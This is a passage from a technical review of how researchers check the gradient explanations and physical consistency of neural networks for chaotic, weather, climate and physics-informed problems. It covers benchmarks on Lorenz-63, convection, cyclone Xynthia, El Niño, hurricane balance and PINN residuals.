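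Sign agreement distinguished the two references much less clearly, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 with the right one and 0.65 to 0.76 with the wrong one. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to the Lorenz equations, which determine the signs of the sensitivities. The equations can't fully explain it, because multiplying a sensitivity by a negative $x$ reverses its sign. Two other facts contribute: guessing would score 0.5, and $z$ is always positive on the attractor, so weighting by its raw value never reverses a sign. A researcher who reported only sign agreement could easily overlook a mismatch between method and reference.

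Methods in the same family can give different scores. One of the three versions of LRP passes only positive contributions back through the network. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with those of input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two versions.

### A climate problem with known contributions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, had already shown how far sensitivities and contributions can differ. Like the chemists who invented binding rules, they made up a problem whose correct explanation they knew. The inputs are artificial maps of sea surface temperature at 458 grid points, expressed as departures from normal, with the same correlations between places as in real observations. The output, which stands for the climate of some region, is a sum with one term for each point:

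$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

Each $C_i$ is a piecewise linear curve. Point $i$ contributes $C_i(x_i)$ relative to normal temperatures everywhere. A network trained on 900,000 maps reached an $R^2$ slightly above 0.99 on another 100,000, compared with 0.65 for linear regression.

The average correlation with the true contributions was about 0.8 for input times gradient, integrated gradients, a standard version of LRP, and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records how much the output changes. It was almost zero for plain and smoothed gradients.

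The gradients would have scored about the same even with a perfect network. Suppose $C_i(x) = 2x$. A point one degree above normal contributes +2 and a point one degree below contributes −2, but the gradient is +2 in both cases. Since warm and cold departures are equally common, gradients and contributions are unrelated on average. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore treat the gradient as an answer to a different question rather than a bad attribution.

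It is harder to see why the best methods stopped at 0.8. For a sum of this kind, integrated gradients with a zero baseline are exact:

$$x_i\int_0^1 C_i'(\alpha x_i)\,d\alpha = C_i(x_i) - C_i(0) = C_i(x_i).$$

Occlusion is exact too. If the network had learned the function, both methods would have scored 1, apart from small numerical errors, so the shortfall must come mostly from the network, despite its accuracy. Correlation between neighbouring points is a likely cause. If two places nearly always warm together, the network can assign one's contribution to the other with little loss of accuracy, as with mass and height in the falling-body data.

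Mamalakis and colleagues consider a benchmark comparison fair only if the network comes very close to the true function. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a follow-up with image-like inputs, attributes most remaining deviations to the explanation methods because the network's test accuracy exceeds 99%. In the original benchmark, however, integrated gradients and occlusion are exact, which suggests that their deviations come from the network. Accurate outputs don't establish that a network has divided the contributions correctly among its inputs.

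### Worst agreement where the forecasts were best

For each state of the Lorenz network, Higgs and colleagues measured the mismatch in direction between the explanation and its physical reference as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They compared this mismatch with the anisotropy of the physical Jacobian, which is the ratio between the strongest and the weakest stretching of a small change. Anisotropy is high in the corridor and lower in the lobes.

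For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations from −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast error rose weakly with anisotropy (0.23). Explanations therefore agreed with the physics most in the corridor, where forecasts were worst, and least in the stable lobes, where forecasts were best.

Higgs and colleagues suggest that any model will have larger errors in the corridor because the flow itself amplifies them. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) likewise argues that the growth of errors in a chaotic system isn't caused by the model and that training can't remove it. In the lobes, Higgs and colleagues suggest, errors hardly grow, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities, and training penalises them only weakly.

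There is good evidence that a model with low forecast error can still have inaccurate gradients. In principle, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but the slope by up to 10. In *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026) trained two networks on Lorenz-63, the first on trajectories from randomly shifted starting states and the second on ordinary trajectories together with the true Jacobians. Their one-step predictions had similar squared errors, 0.000021 and 0.000014, but the squared error of the first network's Jacobians was 61 times that of the second's.

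A third network, trained only on ordinary trajectories, left the attractor when it ran freely. Kang and colleagues point out that nearby states move apart by only 0.9% on average during one of their time steps, so matching single steps constrains the dynamics very little. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024), networks trained on squared error also produced atypical paths, and training on Jacobians helped.

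These results support the general mechanism, but they don't show that the penalty is weaker in the lobes than in the corridor. A formula that Kang and colleagues use is more helpful here. Let $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{u})$ be the network's forecast error from state $\mathbf{u}$, and $\hat M$ the network's Jacobian. If training states scatter randomly around $\mathbf{u}$ with standard deviation $\eta$ in every direction, the expected squared error is about

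$$\|\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{u})\|^2 + \eta^2\,\|\hat M(\mathbf{u}) - M(\mathbf{u})\|^2,$$

where the second norm adds up the squares of all entries, and a further term becomes negligible as $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{u})$ approaches zero.

This formula has no separate term for the rate at which the flow amplifies errors, so a Jacobian error of a given size adds as much to the loss in a lobe as in the corridor if the training states are equally spread out in both. But the true Jacobian differs in size between the two regions. Suppose the forecast depends on only one input, with a sensitivity of 3 in the corridor and 0.3 in a lobe, and the network wrongly adds a sensitivity of 0.3 to a second input in both places. The extra loss is the same in both, but the cosine between the network's sensitivities and the true ones is 0.995 in the corridor and 0.71 in the lobe.

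Higgs and colleagues' interpretation therefore seems right in relative terms. Training leaves errors that are small compared with the strong sensitivities in the corridor but large compared with the weak ones in the lobes. Part of the trend would then come from using the cosine, which does not depend on absolute size.

The Lorenz equations make such a difference in size likely. They shrink every small volume of states at the same rate, so the product of the three stretching factors over 0.25 time units is $e^{-13.67 \times 0.25} \approx 0.033$ everywhere. Because this product is fixed, the largest factor is usually high when the ratio between the largest and smallest is high. Comparing the absolute Jacobian errors in the lobes and in the corridor would test this explanation.

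Higgs and colleagues also conclude that the network has learned the local dynamics in the corridor. This finding may depend on their clean training data. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) trained networks on Lorenz-63 data with 10% noise. With ordinary training, the learned rates of change were moderately accurate over most of the attractor, but the Jacobians were completely wrong. The rates of change were least accurate where trajectories switch lobes. That is consistent with the larger forecast errors in the corridor, but it is not evidence that a network learns the dynamics especially well there.

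### Four networks that forecast convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, made the same kind of comparison for simulated Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a layer of fluid lies between a warm plate below and a cold plate above. Each state consists of the temperature and two velocity components on a grid of 128 by 64 points, or 24,576 numbers, compared with three for Lorenz-63.

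The team trained four networks on the same 50 simulated runs, with the same loss and optimiser, and tested them on 20 others. Two of the networks, FNO and AFNO, combine information from across the fluid by breaking the flow down into waves. The other two, Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB, use attention weights to combine information from different parts of the grid. Each network forecasts 0.1 time units ahead, then uses its own output as the next input. Over 100 steps, the mean relative error of every network stayed below about 0.12.

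For the sensitivities, the researchers chose a small target region and took its mean temperature after 20 steps as the number of interest. The adjoint model gave the correct gradient with respect to the initial state and to every state in between. In one test run, the early sensitivity lay outside the target, in a long band along the edge of a convective structure that later moved into it. The researchers then compared each network's gradient $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ with the adjoint's $\mathbf{g}$:

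$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{g}}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\|\hat{\mathbf{g}}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}\|}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{g}}-\mathbf{g}\|}{\|\mathbf{g}\|}.$$

The table gives approximate averages over the 20 test runs.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine with adjoint | Relative error of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
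| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

Swin Transformer's forecasts were almost as accurate as IFactFormer-RB's over these 20 steps, but its gradients were no better than those of the network with the least accurate forecasts. The difference between the networks was the same for other target regions and longer forecasts.

A map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have a relative error of exactly 1, so three of the four networks produced maps that were further from the correct gradients than a blank map. A wrong pattern alone can't explain this, because scaling a map down far enough always brings its error to 1 or less, so the gradients must also have been too large. Swin Transformer's map had exaggerated patches of mixed sign near the target and very little sensitivity along most of the band.

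Another measure of the forecasts, the Nusselt number, gave some warning. It describes how much heat the fluid carries in total, and Swin Transformer eventually did worse on it than AFNO. The differences were still much smaller than those between the gradients, and a single total can't show which parts of the initial state a network relies on.

Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the training objective, which constrains the Jacobian only indirectly, so different architectures can fit the data but learn different sensitivities. They suggest, for example, that networks based on waves may fail to capture localised effects, but they call this a hypothesis because the networks also differ in size and other respects. The IFactFormer-RB results do show that a network can learn fairly good gradients from these data without being trained on the adjoint.

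### Perturbing the flow to find the fault

A network with a low cosine may still respond correctly to changes of realistic size. Its output might be jagged on a very fine scale, as with the added $0.01\sin(1000x)$, which would make its gradient misleading for such changes. The adjoint might also be a poor guide to how the simulation responds to them, since it too describes only very small changes.

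Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a set of finite perturbations $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the initial state and running both the simulation and the networks from the altered states. If $s$ is the target temperature in the simulation and $\hat s$ the one that a network forecasts, they could make three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ with the actual change in $s$ | Whether the adjoint describes the simulation | Small difference, except for the largest perturbations |
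| $\hat{\mathbf{g}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ with the actual change in $\hat s$ | Whether the gradient describes the network | Close match for every network |
| Change in $\hat s$ with the change in $s$ | Whether the network responds like the fluid | Errors well above those in the first row |

The gradients were therefore faithful to the networks, and the adjoint was a sound reference over most of the range, so the errors came from the networks themselves. IFactFormer-RB again ranked first, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer, regardless of perturbation size.

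The second comparison tests faithfulness without relying on physics. It covers only the perturbations the researchers tried, but it provides much stronger evidence than is available for most heat maps.

The wrong responses also matter in practice. Forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting states to estimate a forecast's uncertainty. Swin Transformer would give a misleading estimate, although its single forecasts were the second best. Forecasters also use gradients to correct the starting state. Chrust explains in *Tangent linear and adjoint models for variational data assimilation* that they measure how far a simulation departs from the observations, then use the adjoint to reduce the mismatch. With a gradient like Swin Transformer's, this procedure could adjust the fluid close to the target when the error lay upstream.

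## Weather and El Niño models without an exact reference

Unlike the convection networks, weather networks have no exactly matching adjoint model. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with physics-based forecasts, and nobody can compute the true gradient of the real atmosphere. The nearest substitute is the adjoint of a different weather model, and for some climate problems researchers don't have a substitute adjoint either.

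### Where cyclone Xynthia got its strength

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, used it to test SFNO, a network that forecasts 73 weather variables six hours ahead on a global grid with a spacing of 0.25°. They ran the network six times, feeding each output back in, to get a 36-hour forecast. The quantity of interest was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay,

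$$KE = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i^2 + v_i^2),$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the eastward and northward winds at grid point $i$. They compared its gradient with the one that an earlier study had computed with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

The two sets of maps were very similar. In both, the wind over the bay depended strongly on a narrow filament of moist air stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in the filament, and less on either side of it, would have strengthened the storm. Sensitivity to the north–south wind had the same S-shaped pattern in both models. When the team lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the network's sensitive areas moved west, as they should, because weather there travels east.

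The network's patterns were coarser, however, and their peaks were lower. The network was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. It depended more on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, than on any other variable. COAMPS calculates geopotential from its other variables, so its adjoint gives no separate sensitivity to geopotential for comparison. In real weather, geopotential is closely related to temperature and wind, so a network may be able to use it in their place with little loss of accuracy.

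Baño-Medina and colleagues then changed the initial state along the gradient by at most about 1 m/s and 1 K, comparable to the uncertainty in that state. Adding the change raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting the change lowered it by about as much. When they moved the change 20° west, or 20° west and 25° north, it had little or no effect on the forecast.

These results are mainly evidence that the gradient is faithful to the network, because a small step along a correct gradient raises the output whether or not the relationships the network has learned are physically sound. The comparison with the earlier COAMPS experiments is more informative about the physics. In COAMPS, similar changes also strengthened the storm in a similar pattern, but they affected sea-level pressure more. Baño-Medina and colleagues think the network may not link its variables consistently.

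Higgs and colleagues take the close match as a sign that the network has learned somewhat realistic dynamics instead of purely statistical associations. Such associations might make it sensitive to very distant places. Their interpretation seems fair for the location and sign of the main sensitivities, but Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison purely qualitative, and it covers one storm. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a summary by the research centre that led the study, suggests that the method could sometimes replace computationally demanding physical models. Doyle and Lloveras provide broader evidence in their conference slides, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (2026), which report a correlation of at least 0.7 between machine-learning and physical sensitivities in over 100 cases.

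### A disturbance that stayed in place

In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about using networks' gradients for data assimilation (correcting the starting state with observations). They tested GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, and NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for air flow with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. They compared both with the adjoint of MPAS-A, another physics-based model.

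They first confirmed that GraphCast's derivatives predicted its response to small changes, so any odd behaviour came from the network. They then changed the west–east wind at a single point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In both GraphCast and MPAS-A, a wave-like response spread downstream, but in GraphCast a strong disturbance also remained at the original point. Air moving at 50 m/s, a typical speed in a jet stream, travels 1,080 km in six hours, so most of the disturbance should have moved on.

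Tian and colleagues also calculated how the temperature at that point depended on conditions six hours earlier. In MPAS-A it was sensitive to temperature upstream, whereas in GraphCast it was sensitive only to temperature at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind extended upstream in a pattern similar to MPAS-A's but noisier, and its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as strong. NeuralGCM had recognisable upstream patterns, with noise at several heights that the team attributes to the model's neural components. They warn that assimilating even one observation with GraphCast's gradient could disturb the forecast far from where the observation was made. Chen and colleagues, who ran the convection benchmark, cite a 2026 article by Tian's team as evidence of such problems.

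Doyle and Lloveras, by contrast, call GraphCast's sensitivities dynamically consistent. The two findings are partly compatible, because they studied the forecast error over a large region five days ahead, while Tian and colleagues studied one point over six hours. Noise that dominates at a single point can largely cancel out in a regional average. But observations often come from single points, so Tian and colleagues' test is closer to what data assimilation requires. Doyle and Lloveras also describe the gradients as valid for ten days or more, but they note that physical adjoints can't be used over periods that long, so the claim can't be checked against one.

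### Why two sound models can disagree

Baño-Medina and colleagues list four differences between the SFNO and COAMPS calculations: the data that supplied the initial state, the variables, the resolution, and the definition of kinetic energy, which included vertical wind only in COAMPS. Because of these differences, the two models' gradients can differ without either model being wrong. If both models simulated the same system in the same variables, differing gradients would show that at least one was wrong.

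The choice of variables alone can change a correct gradient. SFNO describes moisture by relative humidity $h$, the amount of water vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold. COAMPS uses specific humidity $q$, the amount itself. If $q_s(T)$ is the maximum at temperature $T$, then $q = h\,q_s(T)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial KE}{\partial T}\right|_{h} = \left.\frac{\partial KE}{\partial T}\right|_{q} + h\,q_s'(T)\,\frac{\partial KE}{\partial q}.$$

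The left side is the temperature sensitivity in SFNO's variables, and the first term on the right is the temperature sensitivity in COAMPS's variables. They differ even if both models have the physics exactly right. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree it warms, so warming air with 8 g/kg of vapour by one degree at fixed relative humidity also adds about 0.56 g/kg of moisture.

Resolution has a similar effect. Near the Azores, a COAMPS cell 45 km wide covers more than three times the area of a 0.25° cell, so warming it by a degree should affect the storm about three times as much. Unless the maps correct for cell size, this could partly explain why SFNO had lower peaks but a similar total sensitivity across the map.

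Models may also represent different processes. The MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection and radiation, whereas GraphCast's gradient includes whatever the network has learned about them. Moisture affects the wind largely by releasing heat when it condenses, so the adjoint probably understates its importance. GraphCast's stronger sensitivity to humidity therefore isn't clearly an error. The missing processes less easily explain the disturbance that stayed in the jet stream. One possible cause is that GraphCast predicts a change and adds it to the current state, so a spike at one grid point persists unless the network has learned to remove it. It may not have learned this, because real weather maps contain no such spikes. This would be a fault for data assimilation but might matter little in ordinary forecasts.

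A network may even forecast better because its response differs from the physics. In the atmosphere, tiny small-scale disturbances grow extremely fast (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that weather networks lack this effect, although they respond to larger disturbances much as physical models do. The team traced the cause using an idealised system of 8 slow and 256 fast variables. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time intervals, missed the effect, but their forecasts of those variables had about a seventh of the error of networks trained on all the variables.

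Pangu-Weather, a network with separate versions for different time steps, behaved similarly. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the rapid error growth. The 1-hour version's error growth was closer to the physics, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that networks learn how small scales affect large ones without reproducing the small scales' rapid error growth. A gradient describes the response to the smallest possible disturbances, where networks and physical models differ most. A gradient mismatch may therefore come from the scales each model represents rather than from the network relying on the wrong features.

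### Gradients that improve forecasts

Researchers can also test whether a gradient is useful. Vonich and Hakim (2024) used GraphCast's gradient to adjust the initial state for the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, which cut the ten-day forecast error there by over 90%. The adjusted state improved Pangu-Weather's forecast by a similar amount, which suggests that the adjustment corrected real errors in the starting data.

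That result did not hold in general. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that such adjustments cut GraphCast's own error by an average of 86% across 732 start dates. When Pangu-Weather started from the same adjusted states, its average improvement peaked at 21%. Much of the adjustment probably compensated for faults in GraphCast. Following a gradient that is faithful to a flawed model easily produces such adjustments, so a large improvement in the model's own forecasts provides little evidence about the physics.

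To separate the two kinds of error, Vonich and Hakim also let the optimisation make small corrections to GraphCast's weights. They accepted a change to the initial state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64 to 10 percentage points. A second network can thus partly replace a physical reference, but since both networks learned from ERA5, it can't expose errors that they share.

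### El Niño sensitivities without an adjoint

Chen and colleagues then studied El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. They had no trusted adjoint for this problem. CTEFNet, a network trained on simulations from 18 climate models, takes 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data and predicts the sea surface temperature in a central region of the Pacific for the next 24 months. Its forecasts are useful up to 20 months ahead. The researchers computed the gradient of the predicted temperature around the peak of 11 El Niño events, averaged the resulting maps, and kept only the points where the sensitivity was statistically significant across events. They then used three substitutes for the missing reference.

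| Substitute | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stability across events | The main patterns remained when the team left out each of the three extreme events in turn | Whether the average map is typical |
| Agreement with the network's response to finite perturbations | Close match in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian Oceans | The explanation |
| Consistency with known precursors | The patterns fit the accepted development of El Niño | The model, if the explanation is faithful |

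Stability across events shows that a few unusual years did not produce the pattern. But a network that relies on the same shortcut every time would also produce a stable pattern. A purely linear network's pattern would be perfectly stable even if the network were wrong, because its gradient is the same for every input. The significance filter also hides any sensitivity that varies a lot between events, and some of the network's mistakes could be among those hidden sensitivities.

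For the second substitute, Chen and colleagues changed sea temperatures and winds along patterns observed before each event and reran the network. The gradients predicted the network's response well. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) applies the same kind of test to networks that generate climate states. Passing this test doesn't show that a network is right, since all four convection networks passed it.

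Only the third substitute uses knowledge of the climate. The sensitivities were weak 10 to 12 months before the peak. From about nine months before the peak, warmer water in the eastern Pacific and westerly winds over the tropical Pacific raised the predicted temperature. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, and the weaker winds let more warm water flow east. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also raised the prediction, and later so did cooler water in parts of the Indian Ocean. Climate scientists have proposed mechanisms for both effects.

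Chen and colleagues describe this as consistency with established dynamics, not as direct validation. The match in the Pacific is fairly convincing because the feedback implies a specific place, sign and rough timing. The matches elsewhere are weaker evidence. The literature describes many links between the oceans, so a researcher who looks for an explanation after seeing the map has a good chance of finding one. Because the oceans influence each other, a network could also use Atlantic temperatures as an indicator of what the Pacific is already doing. The check would be stricter if researchers wrote down the expected regions, signs and months before computing the gradients.

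### Scoring explanations of climate networks

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, offer climate scientists a more systematic way to judge explanations. They trained two networks to recognise the decade of a simulated map of annual temperatures, and scored several explanation methods against random maps on five properties:

- robustness, whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly;
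- faithfulness, whether changing the inputs with high scores changes the prediction;
- randomisation, whether the explanation changes when the network's weights are scrambled;
- complexity, whether it concentrates on a few inputs;
- localisation, whether it highlights a region chosen in advance.

Only localisation depends on expectations about the climate, so it is the one closest to a law check. The others test the explanation. (Robustness here means something different from the stability across El Niño events.)

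Integrated gradients, input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomisation. Plain and smoothed gradients were about as robust and did better on randomisation, but did worse on faithfulness and complexity. Multiplying by the input may partly explain the worse randomisation scores, since the input's pattern remains in the map whatever the weights are. The gradients' lower faithfulness doesn't contradict the El Niño result, because faithfulness scores typically come from replacing whole input values, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether the gradient predicted the effect of a specified change.

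Bommer and colleagues doubt that a single correct explanation exists, partly because different methods define different quantities. Separate references for each family of methods, like those for the Lorenz network, would avoid that problem but require the equations. Some scores also depended on the type of network, so Bommer and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on the task at hand instead of using a general ranking.

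### Hurricane winds that don't fit the pressure

Physics also constrains the forecasts themselves, and testing that requires no explanation of the network. In a mature hurricane, the inward push of the pressure nearly balances the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

$$\frac{v^2}{r} + fv = \frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial r}.$$

Here $v$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $\rho$ the air density, $p$ the pressure, and $f$ depends on latitude. This is called gradient wind balance. At 20° latitude, a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre requires the pressure to rise outwards by about 0.6 hPa per kilometre. If a network forecasts that wind with a rise of only 0.3 hPa per kilometre, its pressure field can balance a wind of just 35 m/s, even though either field could look like a realistic hurricane by itself.

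Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a test of Pangu-Weather and another network, Aurora, on roughly 200 storms outside their training periods. Both predicted the storms' paths very well, and many of the wind fields looked realistic. But the winds deviated notably from gradient wind balance, particularly near the centre, and both networks tended to make the inner core too large. Agreement with ERA5 would not have shown that the winds were accurate, because ERA5 itself underestimates storms' peak intensity.

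Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, are more positive about the same two networks and two others. They found average path errors below 200 km after four days and winds that were always too weak, but they judged the physical fields consistent with each other. They looked for features such as a warm core and air flowing inwards at low levels. A storm can have both and still violate the balance equation, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

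Other output checks have found similar faults. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* examines storms that hit the UK in February 2020. A forecast that overestimates a storm's central pressure should usually underestimate its winds too, but errors in such linked variables were less correlated in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in a physics-based model. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep learning weather prediction model*, fine-scale noise in the forecasts of a network called Bris disrupted some of the balances in a windstorm.

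Checks like these can cover hundreds of storms and need no adjoint. A clear violation is a fault in the forecast regardless of which inputs the network relied on, but the checks don't show what caused the fault. A network could rely on the right moist air over the Atlantic and still blur the storm's core, because training on average error rewards smooth forecasts. It could also produce balanced winds while responding wrongly to a change upstream, which only a test of its sensitivities would reveal.

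## Physics-informed neural networks

Training for the hurricane networks did not use gradient wind balance, so researchers could use it to test the networks' forecasts. A physics-informed neural network (PINN), by contrast, is trained with the equation for a physical law. It takes a position and a time and outputs the value of a physical quantity, such as temperature, at that place and time. Training adjusts the network until its output roughly satisfies the equation. Each network usually represents one solution, such as how one metal bar cools from one starting state.

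Krasowski, Klausen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trust in PINNs* that ordinary attributions don't carry over to these networks, because the inputs are coordinates instead of meaningful features. Attributing a predicted temperature to position and time, for example, only shows that temperature depends on where and when it is measured, which is already known. Researchers have therefore looked at how far the output violates the equation, which training points shaped the output, and how the output responds to changes inside the network.

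### The equation as a training target

Es'kin, Davydov and colleagues (2023), in *About Optimal Loss Function for Training Physics-Informed Neural Networks under Respecting Causality*, write a typical problem as $u_t + \mathcal{N}[u] = 0$, plus a starting state and conditions at the edges. Here $u_t$ is the rate of change over time, and $\mathcal{N}$ contains the rest of the equation, such as derivatives in space. The network $u_\theta$ minimises a composite loss:

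$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{ic}\mathcal{L}_{ic} + \lambda_{bc}\mathcal{L}_{bc} + \lambda_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r} |R(t_i, x_i)|^2, \qquad R = \frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t} + \mathcal{N}[u_\theta].$$

The terms $\mathcal{L}_{ic}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{bc}$ are the mean squared errors in the starting state and at the edges. $R$ is the residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation. The software computes it at chosen places and times, called collocation points. Training needs no examples of the correct solution, though developers can add a term for measurements. They have to choose the weights $\lambda$, often by trial and error.

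A common test problem, which Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Training PINNs*, use as an illustration, is the convection equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad u(x, 0) = \sin x.$$

If the two ends of the domain are joined, the solution is $u = \sin(x - \beta t)$, a wave that travels at speed $\beta$ without changing shape.

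### Small residuals and wrong solutions

The convection equation doesn't determine the solution by itself, since $u = 0$ satisfies it exactly. Only the starting state rules this out, and the loss enforces the starting state only at $t = 0$. Suppose that a network outputs a wave that fades steadily until time $T$:

$$u_\theta = \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\sin(x - \beta t), \qquad R = -\frac{1}{T}\sin(x - \beta t).$$

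For $T = 100$, the starting state is exactly right and the mean squared residual is only 0.00005. The residual is small everywhere, but its effects accumulate, so the wave has half its proper height at $t = 50$ and is gone at $t = 100$.

The wave could also vanish abruptly between two collocation times, in which case the residual would be zero at every training point and enormous in the gap. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) describes failures of this kind, in which the network learns a trivial solution over large regions and high residuals occur only in narrow bands along their borders. In *A unified scalable framework for causal sweeping strategies for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), an ordinary PINN trained on a long convection problem converged to zero. The residual at late times was exactly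 zero, so it did not move the network towards the right answer there.

More collocation points leave fewer gaps where a network can violate the equation. *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026) warns that with only 10 points per training step, a network can have a small residual at those points without satisfying the equation elsewhere. *A Systematic Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Network Architectures* (2026) compares runs with 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points on a problem about ions near electrodes. All three ended with a training loss of about 0.001, but the error against a conventional simulation was lower with more points. There was only one run of each size, but the comparison shows that runs with similar training losses can have different errors.

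Residuals from different equations also can't be compared directly to judge which network is more accurate. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) trained one network on a damped spring and another on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid with viscosity. The spring network had a mean squared residual of about 200 and an error of 1.1%. The Burgers network had a residual about a million times smaller but an error of 3.9%. Most of the difference in residuals arises because the spring equation multiplies small errors in position by the stiffness constant, which is 400.

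For some equations, mathematicians can prove that a small residual implies a small error. *Robust error estimates of PINN in one-dimensional boundary value problems* (2024) proves that, for one class of linear equations, the mean squared error is very likely at most a constant times the loss. The constant contains the fourth power of the domain's length, so the guarantee can be weak on a long domain. *Error estimates for physics informed neural networks approximating the Navier-Stokes equations* (2022) bounds the error for fluid flow using residuals over the whole domain and its boundary, but training measures residuals only at the collocation points.

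### Fitting early times first

In the convection problem, each state follows from earlier ones. The ordinary loss still gives every time the same weight, so a network can settle on zero at late times before the correct wave has reached them from the initial time. Time order suggests training a PINN on earlier times first, whereas in patient records it limits which inputs a model may use.

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary training, which covers all times at once, with training that moves forward one time step after another. On one problem, ordinary training did very poorly, but stepping forward recovered the solution. Both methods used the same number of collocation points, so a shortage of points doesn't explain the difference. The researchers note that a solution is also simpler to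 approximate over a short time span, so time order may not be the whole explanation either.

Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris proposed a more gradual method in *Respecting causality for training physics-informed neural networks*. They divide time into slices $t_0, t_1, \dots$ and give the residual loss of slice $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{i-1}\mathcal{L}_r(t_k)\right), \qquad w_0 = 1.$$

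A slice has little weight until the losses of all earlier slices are small. For example, with $\varepsilon = 10$ and a loss of 0.1 in each of the first ten slices, the next slice has a weight of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Once those losses have fallen to 0.001 each, its weight is 0.90.

This makes it harder for the network to settle on zero at late times while the early residuals are still large. But whether it prevents the slow fading described above can depend on the choice of $\varepsilon$. With 100 slices, the fading wave's losses add up to only 0.005, so the weights never fall below 0.95 if $\varepsilon = 10$. With $\varepsilon = 1000$, the last weights would be below 0.01, and training would concentrate on the early errors.

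The review *Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs) as intelligent computing technique* (2024) concludes that respecting time order during training can improve PINNs considerably. This improves training but doesn't verify the solution, which can still be wrong.

### Can the training law also be the test?

The training loss includes the residual at the collocation points, so a low residual there is as unsurprising as high accuracy on training examples. (Training a network to produce particular explanations weakens those explanations as a test in the same way.) Measuring the residual at new points is better because it can reveal a wave that vanishes between the old points, but the slowly fading wave would still have a low residual.

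Researchers can test whether training has solved the equation by comparing the network's output with a conventional numerical solution, or by checking a consequence of the equation that the loss doesn't contain. In the convection problem, for example, the average of $u^2$ over the domain must stay constant. For the fading wave, that average drops to a quarter of its starting value by $t = 50$, which is much easier to notice than a mean squared residual of 0.00005.

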